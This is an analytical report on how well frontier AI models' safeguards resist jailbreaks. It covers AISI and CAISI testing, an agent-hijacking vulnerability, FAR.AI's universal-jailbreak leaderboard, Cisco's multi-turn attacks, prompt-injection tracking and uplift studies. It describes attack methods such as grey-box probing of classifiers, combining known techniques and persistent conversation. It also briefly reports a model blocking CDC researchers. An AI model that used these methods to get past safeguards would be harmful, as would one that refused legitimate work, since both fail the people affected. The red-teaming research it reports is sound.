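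AISI also measures what models can do with their safeguards removed. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* covers a simulated company network that AISI spent five months building. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes of the model's working time and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The OpenAI models in the test lacked the public versions' guardrails against cyberattacks, so the result doesn't measure how hard GPT-6.2 Astra is to jailbreak, but it does mean that a successful jailbreak could do more harm.

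### CAISI and the hijacked agent

CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities for about a year when it began examining the security of ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It looked for ways an outside attacker could take control of the agent while it worked for an innocent user, whereas AISI tests for jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model.

CAISI's team found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, partly by using the agent itself. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The team at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the complete attack worked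 about half the time.

OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. This attack depended partly on conventional software flaws, which engineers can often find and remove. A jailbreak usually can't be traced to a single faulty line of code, so fixing one takes longer and is less certain to work.

The finding illustrates why a government team with experience in both machine learning and traditional security can be useful, since a team with only one of those skill sets would probably have missed the full attack. It isn't evidence for or against universal jailbreaks. CAISI also had a role in restoring access to Fable 5 after a US government directive suspended it.

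### What hired testers found

Before GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI had expert testers attack its biological and cyber safeguards. In biology, sustained attacks could make the model itself fail, but the separate safety classifier identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from the biological and cyber testing.

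The biology result is a good example of layered safeguards working as intended, because an attacker who got the model to answer would still have had to get past the classifier. But the claim covers only "verified", "high-severity" jailbreaks. It leaves out those that the company couldn't confirm or rated as less serious, and gives no count of either.

For GPT-5.6, the four private organisations combined human experts with automated methods. OpenAI changed its policies and safeguards during the test in response to their findings, and says it had dealt with all of them by launch. Meanwhile, AISI was finding universal cyber jailbreaks in the same model with similar access. The private testers may have found comparable ones, but OpenAI's card doesn't describe their findings or how serious they were.

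Four private organisations also attacked GPT-6 Astra. This time, OpenAI reports that they found no jailbreak that met its criteria, which differ from those for GPT-5.6. OpenAI first checked how much prohibited behaviour a method unlocked, and then how much of its skill the model kept. For cyber jailbreaks, it used a small part of ExploitBench and then the full benchmark. A method that unlocked prohibited answers but made the model much worse at hacking might not have counted.

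This result of zero is encouraging because the testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. But without the number of hours or attempts, no one can calculate a limit on how often such attacks succeed. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks of Astra that helped with exploit development, so the private testers either missed some weaknesses or never had the chance to find them.

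The Astra card's section on jailbreak testing covers OpenAI's own attacks and tests by the four private organisations and the nonprofit SecureBio, but it mentions no safeguard test by AISI or CAISI. Because AISI had already produced results on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, a test of Astra by the same institute would have been the most informative comparison OpenAI could offer.

SecureBio measured something simpler, namely whether the safeguards refuse harmful biology requests and allow harmless ones.

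| SecureBio's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra let through about half as many of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused, but it refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. OpenAI's own biology tests found changes in the same direction.

OpenAI scored Astra's responses to severe biology requests as 99.8% safe, even with the monitors off, while SecureBio found that a safeguarded version answered 17.1% of the requests it should have refused. The most likely explanation is that SecureBio's test includes requests that OpenAI's policy allows. SecureBio noted in its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that answers other than refusals can vary a lot in risk, so the 17.1% is not a rate of dangerous answers. The difference shows how much a developer's score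 can depend on the developer's own definition of harm, which is hard to notice without questions written by someone else.

### Does grey-box access exaggerate the danger?

OpenAI points out that real attackers, unlike AISI in 2025, can't read a monitor's reasoning or see its policies, and can lose their accounts. AISI could therefore find some failures that a malicious user would be much less likely to find.

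Seeing each classifier's verdict is somewhat like hearing a click whenever one dial of a combination lock is in the right place. If the lock has three dials of 20 positions each, someone who hears the clicks needs at most 60 tries, while someone who learns only whether the lock has opened may need 8,000. Ordinary users are somewhere between the two, since Fable 5 tells them when it has blocked a request.

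Account bans also make attacks harder. AISI thought that anyone trying to develop a universal attack on OpenAI's 2025 biological safeguards would probably attract attention and eventually lose their account. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such an attack takes 100 flagged attempts, each with a 5% chance of a ban. A casual user with one account would have only a 0.6% chance of reaching the end. An organised group that could keep opening new accounts would expect just five bans, so it might need about six accounts, and the bans would only be an inconvenience.

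The main argument for grey-box testing, which gives testers some information about the safeguards, is that testers have less time than attackers. AISI's testers work on a model for days or weeks before launch, whereas many more attackers can keep trying for as long as the model stays available. Information about the safeguards can also leak or become easier to guess as people study them. Giving trusted testers this information early lets the developer find weaknesses before a patient attacker does.

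The extra access helps people find a jailbreak but may not be needed to use it. If AISI's method leaked, someone with an ordinary account might be able to copy it without seeing a classifier's verdict. Monitoring could still catch that person, particularly over a long task, but the hardest part of the work, finding the jailbreak, would already be done.

A grey-box success is strong evidence that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show reliably how long an outsider would take to find it. A weakness that AISI found in six hours could take a capable criminal group weeks. Developers could measure the difference by giving one team grey-box access and an equally skilled team ordinary accounts that can be banned. If the second team took 20 times as long, a six-hour result would correspond to about 120 hours of work, which is still within reach of a small group.

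### What it means to fix a jailbreak

To fix a jailbreak, a developer normally reproduces the attack from the tester's records, changes the safeguards to stop it and runs the attack again. The developer then keeps the attack as a regression test, rerunning it on later versions to make sure the fault hasn't come back.

The first step depends on good records, so OpenAI asks its private testers to submit the full course of each attack. Repairs differ most in quality at the second step. A narrow repair might teach a classifier to recognise the wording of one jailbreak, while a broader one would remove the weakness that made that jailbreak and many like it possible.

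The third step went wrong with GPT-5.5. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times after AISI reported its universal jailbreak, but the version it then gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model on April 23, 2026, and the model's card reports no outside confirmation that the updates had stopped the attack. The card does say that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, but this covers only those from the hired testers' campaigns, not AISI's.

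An outside retest is valuable even though OpenAI may have repeated AISI's attack itself. The person who found a jailbreak knows which variations to try, while the developer's engineers may check only that the original no longer works.

By the launch of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and stop each jailbreak that AISI had reported. AISI still expected further testing to find similar ones, understandably, since it had found universal jailbreaks in every round even though OpenAI kept strengthening the safeguards between rounds.

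The time testers need to find the next jailbreak is a useful measure of how broad the last repair was. Suppose a model has 100 universal jailbreaks, all equally easy to find, and testers need 5 hours on average to find one. If OpenAI removes only the one they found, the next will take 5.05 hours on average. If the repair also removes 89 related ones, the next will take 50 hours on average. OpenAI says AISI often needed only hours but gives no times for individual rounds. Publishing those times would help outsiders judge the repairs, though the testers' growing experience would shorten the later times.

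The overlap between teams' findings could also help show how many jailbreaks remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that AISI found 6 jailbreaks of a model, private testers found 8, and 2 were the same. The equivalent estimate would be 6 × 8 ÷ 2, or 24 in total. The teams would have found 12 different jailbreaks between them, so about 12 would remain. The method assumes that all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, which they aren't. Both teams are likely to miss the hard ones, so the true number would probably be higher. But if two strong teams hardly ever found the same jailbreak, that would be a clear warning that many were left.

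Regression tests check that fixes still work after later changes to the model or its safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran old jailbreaks and found no material loss of protection. It also runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme for jailbreaks that people report after release. A newer model can still be less resistant to jailbreaks than the one before it. According to the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance get worse and adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests. thezvi thinks the adjustment only partly made up for the decline.

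## How do the safeguards of different companies compare?

Developers' own results are hard to compare because each company writes its own test questions and decides what counts as a failure. FAR.AI avoided this problem in July 2026 by sending the same attacks to the leading models of four companies. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 from xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, but none in Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic or GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

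### One test for four models

The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. Half are technical requests that would be dangerous to answer whatever the reason for asking. The other half are less technical but state a harmful aim openly. A jailbreaker has to get answers to both kinds, since either half alone falls short of the 75% pass mark.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model that FAR.AI had jailbroken, wrote or selected the requests. Two outside experts then rated each technical request. They mostly agreed, but agreed less on chemistry and explosives, where many procedures also have ordinary industrial uses.

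Of the 1,500 attacks, 1,000 were random combinations of FAR.AI's building blocks. One experienced red-teamer put together the other 500, favouring combinations that had worked before but not tailoring them to any model.

Sending every attack with every request to all four models would have taken 2.16 million queries, so Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds. In the first, which took 240,000 queries, they tried each attack on 8 requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests per domain, again keeping those that succeeded on at least half. In the last round, they used all 72 requests per domain and raised the pass mark to 75%.

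This screening probably caused FAR.AI to miss very few jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works on exactly 75% of requests would fail the first round about 3% of the time and the second about 0.2% of the time.

FAR.AI ran Grok and Gemini at their highest reasoning settings but screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference favoured Grok and Gemini, the two models that did badly.

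### The gap between the models

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

An attack counts in this table if it was universal in at least one domain. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini is too large to be due to luck. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been as easy to jailbreak as Gemini, the chance of 1,000 random attacks all failing against it would have been about 1 in 77 million.

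FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), counts 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Each is a different combination, but many share the same few building blocks, so a developer might stop dozens with one fix. The expert-built attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones. The red-teamer apparently made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but didn't find new kinds.

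FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. The UK's AI Security Institute had taken only six hours to find one in GPT-5.5 that April. OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards, but the difference is still a reason not to assume that a model has no universal jailbreaks just because FAR.AI found none.

The claim of a "hundredfold gap" is less certain than the order of the models, because it compares figures calculated in different ways. The $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini are FAR.AI's spending on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies totals of about $3,700 and $5,000. The $14,200 comes from the cost formula explained earlier.

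If the second calculation is used for every model, a universal cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok and $581 for Gemini. The published lower bound for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, $14,200, is 69 times the Grok figure and 24 times the Gemini figure. If the bound for an attacker who screens attacks should be nearer $1,100, as calculated earlier, a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least 5 times as much as one of Grok and about twice as much as one of Gemini. The true gap could be far larger, but FAR.AI did not search long enough to find out.

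### Biology and cyber

FAR.AI also sent the 360 requests without any jailbreak and recorded what share the company's systems blocked before the model began to answer. The table combines these shares with the second calculation of the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

| Domain | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100% blocked, none found | 90%, none found | 99%, none found | 82%, none found |
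| Cyber | 100%, none found | 88%, none found | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |
| Chemistry | 100%, none found | 1%, none found | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100%, none found | 11%, none found | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100%, none found | 8%, none found | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |

In biology, all four companies blocked most of these requests before they reached the model, and random search found no universal jailbreak of any model. The companies differed much more in cyber. Anthropic and OpenAI blocked most of the cyber requests, while Google and xAI blocked none and relied on the model to refuse them.

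*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an even lower price for Grok in cyber, $24, which is again spending divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. If a fifth of the spending on Grok went on cyber requests, about 30 of the 1,000 random attacks would have been universal cyber jailbreaks.

Early blocking can't fully explain the differences between companies. OpenAI blocked almost none of the chemistry requests, yet no attack on GPT-5.6 Sol was universal in chemistry, so the model's refusals or later checks must have provided the protection. Grok was the cheapest model to jailbreak in chemistry, even though xAI blocked 39% of the plain chemistry requests. A filter that blocks a plain request may miss the same request when it is disguised.

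Grok shows that a company can quickly improve its safeguards in one domain without improving them in others. The expert-built attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3, but none worked on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, FAR.AI found about as many jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 as of Grok 4.3, or more. A better biology filter could explain the improvement, though FAR.AI doesn't give blocking rates for Grok 4.3.

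Some of Grok's failures didn't require a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, and Grok gave a prohibited answer at least once to 15 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini each did so for one request, and Fable 5 for none.

FAR.AI tested only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would match Fable 5's perfect blocking record. The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often strict safeguards block legitimate users. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 on biology before Anthropic loosened the model's broad launch settings in August, so the result applies to a version that customers no longer use.

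### How reliable the grading is

FAR.AI's grading software counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was helpful enough, stayed on topic and contained at least half of the harmful details in a set of reference answers. Across the 600 attempts that FAR.AI's staff labelled by hand, the software missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% pass mark (0.75 ÷ 0.764). In explosives, where the software missed 27% of successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 73% on average. Yet FAR.AI found universal explosives jailbreaks of both Grok and Gemini, at low cost. It is unlikely that hundreds of attacks were nearly perfect, so the software probably missed mostly weaker answers. In that case, the pass mark is only slightly stricter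 than it looks.

The software might also have overlooked successes against the strongest models. The 600 hand-labelled attempts included 200 against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the staff found no successes among those 200. By the rule of three, the true share of successes in attempts like these is probably below 1.5%. This suggests that grading errors didn't produce the zeros, although none of the 600 attempts was against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

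The grading is weak evidence of whether the answers were correct. The labellers weren't experts in the five domains, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check. The reference answers came from the jailbroken DeepSeek model, which is free to download. An attack on Grok could therefore count as a success even if it produced errors, or only half of what anyone could get from DeepSeek. Timm and colleagues plan to measure answer quality in later versions of the leaderboard.

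### What FAR.AI left out

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Its main omission is adaptive attacks. These are most useful against well-defended models, so leaving them out probably helps Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol the most. Grok and Gemini failed even without them.

FAR.AI didn't test agentic tasks, and that gap matters most in cyber. An attack that gets a model to explain a piece of malware might trigger a block when the model starts building it. An attack that fails in a single message might also succeed over a long task, which gives the attacker more ways to hide the task's purpose. The UK institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked on long agentic tasks.

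These gaps affect the comparison between the two pairs of models less than the comparison between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's results give no reason to think either of these two models is better defended, because both got the same score on a test that was too easy to reveal a difference between them.

### The Minimal Standard as a floor

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the leaderboard. A model meets the standard if its developer has deployed reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards and no known or easily discoverable jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets useful help with the five kinds of harm. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet it.

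FAR.AI intends the standard as a floor, not a certificate of security, on the reasoning that no leading developer has an excuse for being vulnerable to public methods that its competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that developers:

- monitor the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as its answers
- filter requests and answers separately, including text in images or simple codes
- train the model to give its developer's rules priority over a user's instructions
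- test combinations of known jailbreaks, since a model that resists two techniques separately may fail when an attacker combines them

These defences are all publicly documented, and the developers of the stronger models have spent more than a year refining theirs. This makes the standard more persuasive than one requiring defences that nobody has built. xAI and Google also can't plausibly blame the July results on a lack of known solutions, although copying a design is much easier than tuning it to avoid blocking legitimate users.

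The standard's weakness is the phrase "readily discoverable", because the result depends on how hard testers search. A model could pass after 1,000 random attacks and fail after 100,000. FAR.AI suggests that governments use the standard when buying AI systems, but to do so they would need to set the size of the search.

Developers can also prepare for the test. FAR.AI acted responsibly in giving the affected companies an unredacted report so that they could repair the weaknesses. But if a company trains its classifiers on FAR.AI's building blocks, passing the same test later will be weaker evidence of good safeguards. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, and it could keep some new attacks secret so that developers can't train on them.

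### Open-weight models

FAR.AI argues that the weakest available model matters most, because an attacker stopped by one company can try another company's model. Open-weight models complicate that argument, because attackers could still use them even if every hosted model had a perfect score.

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused every plain request, but that each of three jailbreaks succeeded on 98% to 100% of the requests in every domain. The easiest jailbreak took about 15 minutes. Someone had posted it on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on the new one.

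DeepSeek scored as well as Fable 5 on plain requests, which shows that such scores are a poor measure of resistance to attack. FAR.AI also ran the attacks through DeepSeek's own paid service, where the company could have added classifiers. Any safeguards it had added there evidently did not stop a published jailbreak.

Struppek and colleagues don't say how many requests they used, but their percentages are consistent with about 250, which is enough to be confident that the attacks nearly always work. They also found that the jailbroken model kept almost all of its normal ability in biology, chemistry and coding. FAR.AI names no outside funder for this test or for the leaderboard.

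Governments paid for the test of another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to develop exploits or carry out cyberattacks. The report mentions no jailbreak, so the institutes apparently didn't need one.

The testers mainly wanted to know how capable the model was, and they compared it with US models whose system-level safeguards they had switched off.

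| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code on the target, out of 41 flaws | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

Kimi K3 offers attackers almost no resistance, but it is also much less capable than the hosted models. It might be enough for attacking a weakly defended network, though someone who needs a new exploit for a modern browser would still have a reason to jailbreak a hosted model. The comparison needs regular updating because Kimi K3 has already overtaken GLM-5.2, which was the most capable open-weight model for cyber as recently as June.

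### Cisco's tests over several turns

Cisco, a networking company that also sells security products, studied what happens when an attacker keeps talking after a refusal. Its staff sent about 2,000 single messages to each of 15 hosted models, then ran a total of 6,986 attacks across the models in which the attacker could change approach during the conversation. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports the share of attacks that succeeded.

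| Model | Single messages | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24% | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

Cisco's results put the companies in much the same order as FAR.AI's, even though Cisco used different models and attacks. FAR.AI's ranking is therefore less likely to be due only to the tools it used. But Cisco counted individual successes, not reusable methods, so its 88% doesn't mean that anyone had a universal jailbreak.

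Cisco's test also covered a much wider range of content, including profanity, hate speech and requests to reveal a model's hidden instructions. Cisco chose many of the prompts because they were difficult, and tested the models without the filters that a finished product may have. The results therefore don't show how well a company's biological or cyber safeguards work.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. An attacker with several turns could always begin with the same message as an attacker with one, so extra turns alone can't make an attack less likely to succeed. The success rate against Nova 2 Lite nevertheless fell from 34% to 8%, so Cisco's two sets of attacks must have differed in other ways. Those differences could also account for some of the ninefold rise for GPT-5.4.

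The two Grok results are easier to interpret because the model and the attacks were the same. Switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A company that picks the faster setting without reasoning to save money may not realise that it is also weakening the safeguards.

Cisco found similar weaknesses in an earlier study of eight open-weight models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single-message attacks. The highest success rate was above 90%, against Mistral Large-2.

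In July, *The Wall Street Journal* reported a separate Cisco test that did concern biological weapons. Constantin and Vivek (2026), in *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, both describe how persistent conversation got past major chatbots' biological safeguards. Constantin says Cisco needed at most five turns with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Constantin's headline links this test to an 88% attack success rate, but Cisco's May report gives that figure for Grok 4.1 Fast on harmful content in general.

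The biology test helps balance FAR.AI's zeros because it involved adaptive conversation. As reported, though, it shows only that the chatbots gave some information they should have withheld, not how often this happened, how dangerous the information was or whether one approach worked across many requests.

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal matters for Congress, took a similar approach. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the office ran four covert tests in two scenarios, using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots at first refused, then gave information that the office judged viable for planning attacks. Four tests are too few to rank the companies, but they suggest that even the better-defended ones can fail against a patient user with no special tools.

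### How Google and xAI responded

FAR.AI shared its findings with all four companies before publishing them. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's security because jailbreaks differ in severity. He added that Google does extensive red teaming and protects its models with several layers of safeguards. SpaceXAI didn't answer a journalist's request for comment.

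Shah's objection is reasonable, since FAR.AI didn't measure how much the answers would help an attacker. But it doesn't explain why hundreds of attacks got through on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain. Google could make a stronger case by publishing severity ratings for the jailbreaks FAR.AI reported, how many hours its own testers worked, and what they found.

Google and xAI both publish model cards, which are documents about a model's abilities and safety tests. FAR.AI criticizes such disclosures in general because companies describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. A company can report a large improvement and still be far behind its competitors. Disclosures can also omit important differences. Help Net Security reports that Conley and Chang found no model card or public benchmark that showed how much a setting like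 Grok's reasoning switch could change a model's safety.

### Rankings since July

All four companies have since released newer models, so the July results are a poor guide to what customers use now. The security company F5 publishes a monthly ranking based on general jailbreaks and other attacks. In August, F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, as FAR.AI did. A later edition of the ranking, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, puts Grok 4.7 third, ahead of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

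xAI may have greatly improved its safeguards between the two models. But F5 doesn't focus on biology or cyber, and Grok 4.5 already showed that a model can become safer in one area without improving in others. Only a new test of Grok 4.7 in FAR.AI's five domains would show whether the gaps from July have closed.

Gray Swan, the company that ran Anthropic's bug bounty for Fable 5, launched a broader tracker of AI model safety in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones and that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls the findings, though it also works with companies whose models it ranks, including Anthropic and Nvidia.

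Google did best in the part of the tracker that covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for someone else. Two versions of Gemini 4 had the lowest rates, with testers compromising them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. These results measure how well the models protect their users from outsiders, so a company would need a different test to find out how well Gemini 4 resists users who want to misuse it.

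## How much harm can a working jailbreak do?

Google's Gemini 4 Neon scores 6.2% for biological misuse in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The score is the chance that the model's safeguards fail within one attempt. It doesn't show whether the resulting answers were any good, or whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere.

If a jailbreak gets a model to write ransomware, the program may not run, or it may be no better than ransomware that criminals already sell. News of a jailbreak usually shows only that the model complied. The harm also depends on the quality of the answer and on uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with the model than with other available tools.

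A jailbroken model can't do more than the same model could without safeguards, so the uplift from the unrestricted model is an upper limit on the uplift from any jailbreak. A jailbreak that makes the model less accurate will provide less uplift than that.

### How much skill a jailbroken model keeps

In *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, a loss they called the jailbreak tax. Answers about weapons are hard to grade, so the researchers made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke those models. They tried eight jailbreaks on five benchmarks. All eight got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%. A jailbreak that reduced accuracy that much would be nearly useless to an attacker.

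The jailbreak tax, meaning the performance a model loses when jailbroken, has fallen as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of the company's Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers used five multiple-choice benchmarks, mainly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score.

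Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score when jailbroken. Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking setting, lost 7.7%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on every benchmark and came within a few percentage points of the ordinary Opus 4.5 on four of the five. On most of these benchmarks, then, an attacker who jailbreaks Opus 4.6 gets roughly the performance of its predecessor.

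The improvement seems to be mainly because stronger models handle disguised requests better. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks encoded the question, and Haiku 4.5 often failed to decode it. The representative jailbreaks that didn't use encoding lowered the score of every model from Sonnet 4 upwards by less than 10%.

Jailbreaks also lowered scores more on questions that need more reasoning. Averaged over all the models, scores fell by 21.8% on the benchmark that required the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that mostly tested recall. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as suggestive because they used only five benchmarks, which also differed in other ways.

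An average over 28 jailbreaks understates the risk, because an attacker needs only the best one. Most of the 28 rarely got past Anthropic's classifiers. The automated attack that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026 got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past them, depending on the model. It lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%, and versions that were better at fooling the classifier did not make the model less accurate. Anthropic has since retrained its biology classifiers, so the attack may get past them less often now, but an attack that does get past may still lower the model's score very little.

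However, multiple-choice scores understate the loss. If a model's score on questions with four options falls from 60% to 40%, the score has dropped by a third. But guessing alone would get 25%, so the share of questions the model can answer without guessing has fallen from about 47% to 20%, a drop of more than half. Real attackers also can't tell which of ten ways of asking gives the best answers unless they can already check the answers.

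Small losses can add up over a long task. In a preliminary test on an agentic task, Zhu and colleagues found that some jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even though the model they tested was a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task about 61% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its success rate at each step to 98%, it will complete the task about 36% of the time, which is also a relative drop of 40%.

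A good enough jailbreak can avoid this loss. The best one OpenAI found for GPT-5.6 Sol barely changed the model's score on CyberGym, where tasks can take hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI selected that jailbreak through a huge automated search, while the 40% figure is an average over several methods that nobody had chosen for long tasks. A determined attacker would also search for a jailbreak that preserves the model's performance.

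Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers, when arguing that a model is safe, not assume that a jailbreak will significantly reduce its capability. That seems right for universal jailbreaks. These experiments didn't test OpenAI's argument about narrow jailbreaks, which is that a model does worse work when every turn needs its own jailbreak.

### What AI added for novices in a laboratory

A jailbroken model that answers test questions well may still be of little help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices, run from June to August 2025. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet.

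In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was significant either. The most noticeable was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

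The percentages correspond to only 4 people completing the core tasks in the AI group and 5 in the other, too few to rule out a large effect. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by almost four fifths to nearly tripling it.

The trial gives better evidence about the overall success rate. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for similar novices with the same help is probably below about 13%. Even if the models helped, they didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists in the time available.

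That conclusion applies to models from mid-2025, now well over a year old. Anthropic has since released several models that it treats as meeting its CB-1 threshold for help with existing weapons. Newer models might be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or a vague description, the task novices most need help with. Only another trial could show how much difference that makes, and it too would take months to produce results.

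The trial provides even less evidence about experts, who face different obstacles. A novice may understand the instructions and still contaminate the cells. An experienced biologist already has the manual skills and might want help with designing an experiment or using a technique from a neighbouring field. Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggests that AI could help trained biologists work outside their speciality, although it had no comparison group working without AI.

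### What AI adds to a cyberattack

In cybersecurity, a model can carry out much of an attack itself, so its performance without human help is some evidence of uplift. In one of the strongest results, from a test by the UK institute, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network on every attempt. The network, called Zero Energy, had no deliberately planted route for an attacker.

The models began with network access but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the slightly older GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run. Its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

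If a jailbreak preserved this ability, a person with little hacking skill could start a serious attack for a few hundred dollars. The jailbreak would have to keep working through hours of activity, though, and the institute ran its test with the models' safeguards switched off. The network also had no human defenders, lacked the cloud services that most companies use, and ran without one of Windows' protections. A configuration mistake also made it easier for the models to reach the network's protected systems.

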